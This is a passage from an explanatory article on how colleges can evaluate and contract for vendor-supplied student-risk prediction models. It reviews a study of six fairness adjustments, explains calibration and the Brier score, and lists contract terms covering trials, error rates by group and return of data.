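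Before adjustment, the copy missed 44 per cent of the domestic students who went on to fail or leave and 56 per cent of the international ones (reported in the paper as false positive rates of 0.438 and 0.563). It flagged 24 per cent of domestic and 8 per cent of international students. The published rates imply that about 34 per cent of domestic and 16 per cent of international students failed or left, and that about 80 per cent of flags were correct in both groups. When base rates differ this much, a model with equal precision for both groups cannot also have equal error rates.

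Part of the gap came from calibration, a routine step. The researchers had added artificial non-completers to the training data to balance the two outcomes, which probably made the copy overstate risk. Calibration lowered the scores, but the researchers kept the threshold at about 50 per cent, so fewer students scored above it. The difference between the two missed-student rates grew from 4 to 12.5 percentage points, which the paper calls a slight widening. A college that recalibrates a vendor's scores should therefore reset the threshold at the same time.

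These are the six methods:

- GetFair searches for one new threshold for everybody, using a reward that combines accuracy with equal flag rates.
- Decoupled classifiers fit a small logistic regression for each group, which turns the model's score into a new one.
- Reject option changes only the decisions on students near the threshold, with scores between 40 and 60 per cent. It takes members of the group it considers deprived off the list and puts the others on.
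- Modification with bias scores (MBS) guesses a student's group from the score and reverses decisions that look both uncertain and linked to the group.
- Bias mitigation trains a stand-in model on the college's own records and switches each student's group to see how far the prediction moves. It then overrides the decision for the most affected students in the smallest group.
- Group-balanced conformal prediction (GBCP) gives each group its own threshold, so that it flags the same share of each.

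The researchers ran each method separately for residency, gender and age. The table gives the results for the first two, in per cent.

| | Flagged, domestic / international | Missed, domestic | Missed, international | Missed, women | Missed, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 24 / 8 | 44 | 56 | 56 | 41 |
| GetFair | 21 / 8 | 50 | 56 | 61 | 45 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 24 / 8 | 44 | 56 | 56 | 41 |
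| Reject option | 29 / 8 | 38 | 58 | 50 | 34 |
| MBS | 24 / 9 | 44 | 55 | 84 | 73 |
| Bias mitigation | 24 / 4 | 44 | 77 | 56 | 41 |
| GBCP | 53 / 56 | 16 | 9 | 12 | 12 |

Decoupled classifiers changed 23 decisions for age and none for gender or residency. GetFair narrowed the gap in flag rates between domestic and international students, but only by flagging fewer domestic students, so it missed more of those who were struggling.

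MBS did the most damage, raising the missed-student rate from 0.561 to 0.837 for women and from 0.406 to 0.734 for men. It was meant to bring the groups' false-alarm rates within five points of each other, but women and men were already only 3.5 points apart. The likely trigger was a third group, students of unknown gender. The test data included 42 of them, and the copy had wrongly flagged six of the 18 who succeeded. MBS met the five-point limit by taking about 4,800 students off the list. Judging by the published rates, about 3,400 of them went on to fail or leave. A buyer that uses such a method should check whether one tiny group is driving the result.

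GBCP equalised flag rates by flagging about half of all students. McConvey and colleagues point out that 15 advisers with 3,000 new students would each have about 100 to contact in the first weeks of term. They consider a flag rate of 8 to 25 per cent workable, but that range comes from the copy's own flag rates for different groups, which they judged to be in line with typical advising capacity. It is not a measurement of what the college can handle. The target of one half was also their own choice, and a target of 18 per cent for each group would have kept the list at about its original length. The objection then would be that domestic students fail or leave twice as often as international students but would get no more places per head.

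The widest gap was by age, though the paper gives it little attention. The copy missed 43 per cent of struggling students under 25 and 67 per cent of those over 35. Only GBCP came close to removing the difference, and it did so by flagging half of all students.

### When a method helps the wrong group

Reject option and bias mitigation both require specifying which group is disadvantaged. The researchers' versions assume it is the smallest group. For residency, that was international students, whom the copy already predicted to succeed more often than domestic students, so the adjustments raised their predicted success further.

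Both methods treat predicted success as the favourable result, but in student support, students predicted to succeed are taken off the list for help. Bias mitigation removed 706 international students from the list, of whom about 580 were struggling. The share of struggling international students who were missed rose from 56 to 77 per cent. The researchers repeated the procedure with 20 random starting points and got the same result each time, since the size of a group doesn't depend on chance.

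They then changed the rule, so that the group with the lowest predicted success counted as deprived. For residency that was domestic students. Bias mitigation now changed no decisions at all, because the researchers had built its other checks around a minority group. Reject option did change direction:

| Residency, reject option | Before adjustment | Smallest group "deprived" | Lowest predicted success "deprived" |
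|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, domestic / international | 24% / 8% | 29% / 8% | 21% / 12% |
| Missed, domestic / international | 44% / 56% | 38% / 58% | 50% / 46% |
| False alarms, domestic / international | 8% / 2% | 12% / 2% | 5% / 4% |

McConvey and colleagues stress that the redirected method missed more struggling domestic students. But it also brought both error rates close to equal across the two groups, with flag rates inside their range, using only scores and group membership. By their published rates, it missed about 510 more domestic students and 280 fewer international ones, with a list about 300 places shorter. If the college had given those places back to domestic students near the threshold, about 55 per cent of whom were struggling, it would have found roughly 165 more struggling students. The net increase would then have been something like 65 missed students, out of the 11,000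 or so in the test data who did not succeed.

A college could make the same correction more directly by finding which group's struggling students the model misses most often and flagging more students from that group. It would still have to decide whether the rate of missed students is the right measure, and whether it can legally treat the groups differently.

### Fairness theatre

McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases where the measures on a college's dashboard converge while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse. They don't mean deliberate deception. They reserve the term for methods that reclassify students in bulk to make a measure look better, and exclude those that change almost nothing, such as decoupled classifiers. Their clearest example is MBS. After the adjustment, false-alarm rates for women and men converged at below 1 per cent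 because the system was flagging hardly anyone. The result would look excellent on a dashboard that showed only that measure.

The study gives good support for the narrow version of this claim. At any college and with any model, flagging no students equalises false-alarm rates, so a poor adjustment can look fair on a dashboard with a single fairness measure. The misdirected corrections should also recur wherever a method wrongly assumes that the smaller group is the one in need.

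The broader claim, that vendor contracts leave colleges with only the appearance of fairness, has much weaker support. The researchers never compared their copy with the college's real system, because they had no record of its scores or flag rates. Their records come from one college and contain nothing on race, disability or income, and they don't expect their exact figures to apply elsewhere. They also simulated the decisions, so the study doesn't show any college using such an adjustment to look fair.

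Two further gaps seem more serious. McConvey and colleagues did not try to make the same model fairer with full access to it, so nobody can tell how much of the failure came from the closed model and how much from the six methods, several of which they had to adapt. GBCP, for example, was designed to make predictions equally reliable across groups, not to equalise flags. They also did not test the simplest option, which is to set a threshold for each group that equalises missed-student rates. Rodolfa and colleagues did this with almost no loss of precision, and a college can apply the method to a vendor's scores because it needs only scores, group membership and earlier outcomes.

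The Ontario college also had more control than the simulation allowed. Its staff couldn't change the algorithm, but they could add new inputs, and the model used the college's own definition of success. The college may therefore have been able to add a question about money trouble or stop counting transfers as failures. Buyers of a turnkey product have fewer such options.

### Explanations and transfer in a closed model

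A buyer normally can't test whether a model's explanations are faithful, because that requires rerunning the model on altered inputs. A fairness check doesn't require access to the model. The reasons shown to advisers may also be only a selection. According to NC State University's *Understanding the Risk Score* (2021), written for advisers who use EAB's software, EAB's data scientists choose which "influencers" to display, preferring those an adviser can act on. EAB also sets the thresholds at which an influencer counts as positive, neutral or negative.

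Selecting reasons that advisers can act on is sensible, but the list may then leave out the input that raised a student's score most. An adviser who reads the list as a full account of the score will be wrong, and the college has no way to find out how often this happens.

The college can train its own model to imitate the vendor's scores and explain that model instead. It should first check how closely the imitation matches the vendor's scores for students who were not in the training data. Even a close match doesn't show why the vendor's model gave a particular score, since two models can make identical predictions from different inputs. The imitation is safer for finding patterns, such as students from one area having higher scores than their grades would suggest.

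The buyer also needs to know whose records the model was trained on. EAB has trained its models on each client's own records, so the main risk for its clients is that the records are out of date. Other vendors combine records from several colleges, according to *Choosing a Predictive Analytics Vendor* (Palmer, 2018), a guide from New America. Their clients face all the problems of using a model developed elsewhere, and without a description of the source colleges they can't tell whether a bad result comes from a different base rate, different definitions or different students. Palmer warns community colleges that many vendors have worked mainly with four-year institutions and define success to suit them. Some of the colleges she spoke to had bought systems that labelled every student "at risk".

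The vendor's definition of the outcome also deserves suspicion. Vasquez and colleagues analysed 132 public documents from 15 vendors, collected in late 2024. Twelve of the 15 used terms such as "revenue" or "ROI" (return on investment) on their websites, and many presented retention as a way to protect the college's income. The college loses as much tuition when a student transfers as when one drops out, so a vendor selling retention on these terms has little reason to distinguish the two, although an adviser needs to.

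### What to ask for before signing

Recent guidance is mostly too general to put in a contract. *Students at Stake*, a September 2026 report from the US advocacy group Student Defense, rates AI in advising and student services as especially risky (summarised in Sanchez, 2026, *Student Protections Haven't Kept Up With Higher Ed's Adoption of AI*). The report tells college leaders to ask what problem they are trying to solve, whether they have the policies to manage the risks, whether they are being transparent and whether students benefit. These are good questions to ask when deciding whether to buy a model, but the answers won't show whether a particular model misses struggling students over 35.

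Palmer's older guide is more useful for that. The table combines its main requests with a few that follow from the problems above.

| What to put in the contract | What the college can then do |
|---|---|
| A trial on a finished intake, before the long contract begins | Compare the model with its own short regression and its advisers' current rule |
| The probability for each student, as well as any colour | Check calibration and set its own threshold |
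| Missed-student and false-alarm rates by group, every year | See gaps that an overall accuracy figure conceals |
| A full list of inputs and the exact outcome, with notice of any change | Object to an input, and explain a sudden change in the list |
| The colleges, years and students in the training data | Judge how far the model has to transfer |
| Recalibration on the college's latest results, and a rebuild at least once a year | Keep the scores in line with the current base rate |
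| Permission to submit altered test records | Check whether the displayed reasons are faithful |
| Return of data and past scores at the end | Change vendors or build its own model |

The most important step is a trial in which the college sends the vendor the records of a finished intake as they stood in, say, the fourth week of term, and withholds the students' outcomes. If it sends the final records, the model can pick up signs of leaving that would not have existed in week four. Palmer notes that some vendors will refuse, because preparing the data is most of the work, and suggests asking instead for an anonymised analysis from a comparable college. That is a poor substitute, since it shows only how well the model worked at the other college.

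Palmer also gives two numerical standards. An AUC should be at least 0.75, and one of 0.99 or more suggests a mistake, such as results leaking into the inputs. This is a reasonable first check if the AUC comes from students the model had not seen. The second standard is a Brier score below 0.22. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability p and the result y, which is 1 for a student who did not succeed and 0 for one who did:

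Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better, but the score depends heavily on the base rate b. A model that gives every student the same risk, b, has a Brier score of b(1 − b). At the invented college that is 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20, so a model that can't tell any two students apart would pass. At the neighbour, where 14 per cent do not complete, it would score 0.12. A college should ask instead how much the model improves on that:

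improvement = 1 − Brier / (b(1 − b))

At the invented college, a vendor's model with a Brier score of 0.16 would improve by about 21 per cent on a model that gives every student the college's average risk, but at the neighbour the same score would be worse than giving everyone the average there.

For fairness, Palmer recommends a disparate impact analysis to check whether the model flags some groups too often, and advises colleges to direct more support to those groups. A college that offers voluntary help also needs to know which students the model flags too rarely. In the Ontario data, the groups with the lowest flag rates had the highest missed-student rates, and an analysis that looked only for over-flagging would not have detected this.

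### How much vendors will disclose

EAB says it gives each client of its Navigate model a report on the model's accuracy and variables, and a new report whenever it refreshes the model. A college should ask for that report before it signs, and for EAB to add error rates by group. Clients can also get a vendor to change its models, or at least to discuss changes, as when Texas A&M asked for models that don't use race.

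A vendor's public statement about fairness is not evidence that its model is fair, however. Vasquez and colleagues found that vendors often used the language of equity but supported their claims largely with case studies and client testimonials. They also report that EAB mentioned using a parent's payment method as a sign of risk, and payment method could easily stand in for family income. A public-records request showed that EAB's models often included age, gender, race and whether a student's relatives had attended, but seldom included information about anything beyond the individual student, such as average income by postal code.

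A college considering a product can request validation reports from the vendor's existing clients, since a public university's reports may be open to anyone who asks. It can also call the clients' advisers.

A small college may still not get good terms. McConvey and colleagues note that a few large vendors dominate the market, and cite research in which audit rights achieved little because the buyer lacked the skills or the vendor did not cooperate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), a memo about US schools, makes the same point about school districts. It proposes that each state set common purchasing rules, require impact assessments for high-risk systems, and run a team to give districts technical help and hold vendors to account. Colleges in one system could do this without waiting for a state. Ten colleges that buy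 together have more leverage, need only one analyst to run the trial, and can combine their counts for small groups of students.

The college needs notice of changes as well as a good first test. In EDUCAUSE Review's *AI Procurement in Higher Education*, staff at a fictional college discover that an update has added AI features to their existing software without notice. An early warning system could change in the same way between terms. If the vendor replaces the algorithm in January, the autumn's fairness results no longer apply to the model in use, and the college has to repeat the test.

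### Leaving a vendor

The terms for ending a contract are easiest to negotiate before it starts. Palmer reports that some vendors destroy the cleaned data at the end instead of returning it, even though college staff will probably have done much of the cleaning. She recommends that the contract set a format and a deadline for returning the data, require the vendor to delete its own copy and prove it, and cover what happens if another company buys the vendor. Vasquez and colleagues left Hobsons, Blackboard Analytics and others out of their sample because larger firms had absorbed them.

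The college should also get back every past score and flag, with dates. Otherwise, whoever trains the next model can't tell which students' results an adviser's help may have changed.

Building a model in-house is the main alternative. Palmer put the price of a vendor's system in 2018 at between $30,000 and $100,000 a year, plus a one-off fee of up to about $75,000, and estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of colleges had built their own. A college that builds its own may lose the one person who understands the code. Georgia State University began with the vendor EAB and later moved the work into its own institute, according to The EDU Ledger's *The Algorithm in the Advising Office*, but few colleges have its resources.

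A college can fit a short logistic regression to its own grades and credits without an institute. If it keeps this model up to date, it can check each year what the vendor's model adds. It can also keep helping students if the vendor closes or raises its price.
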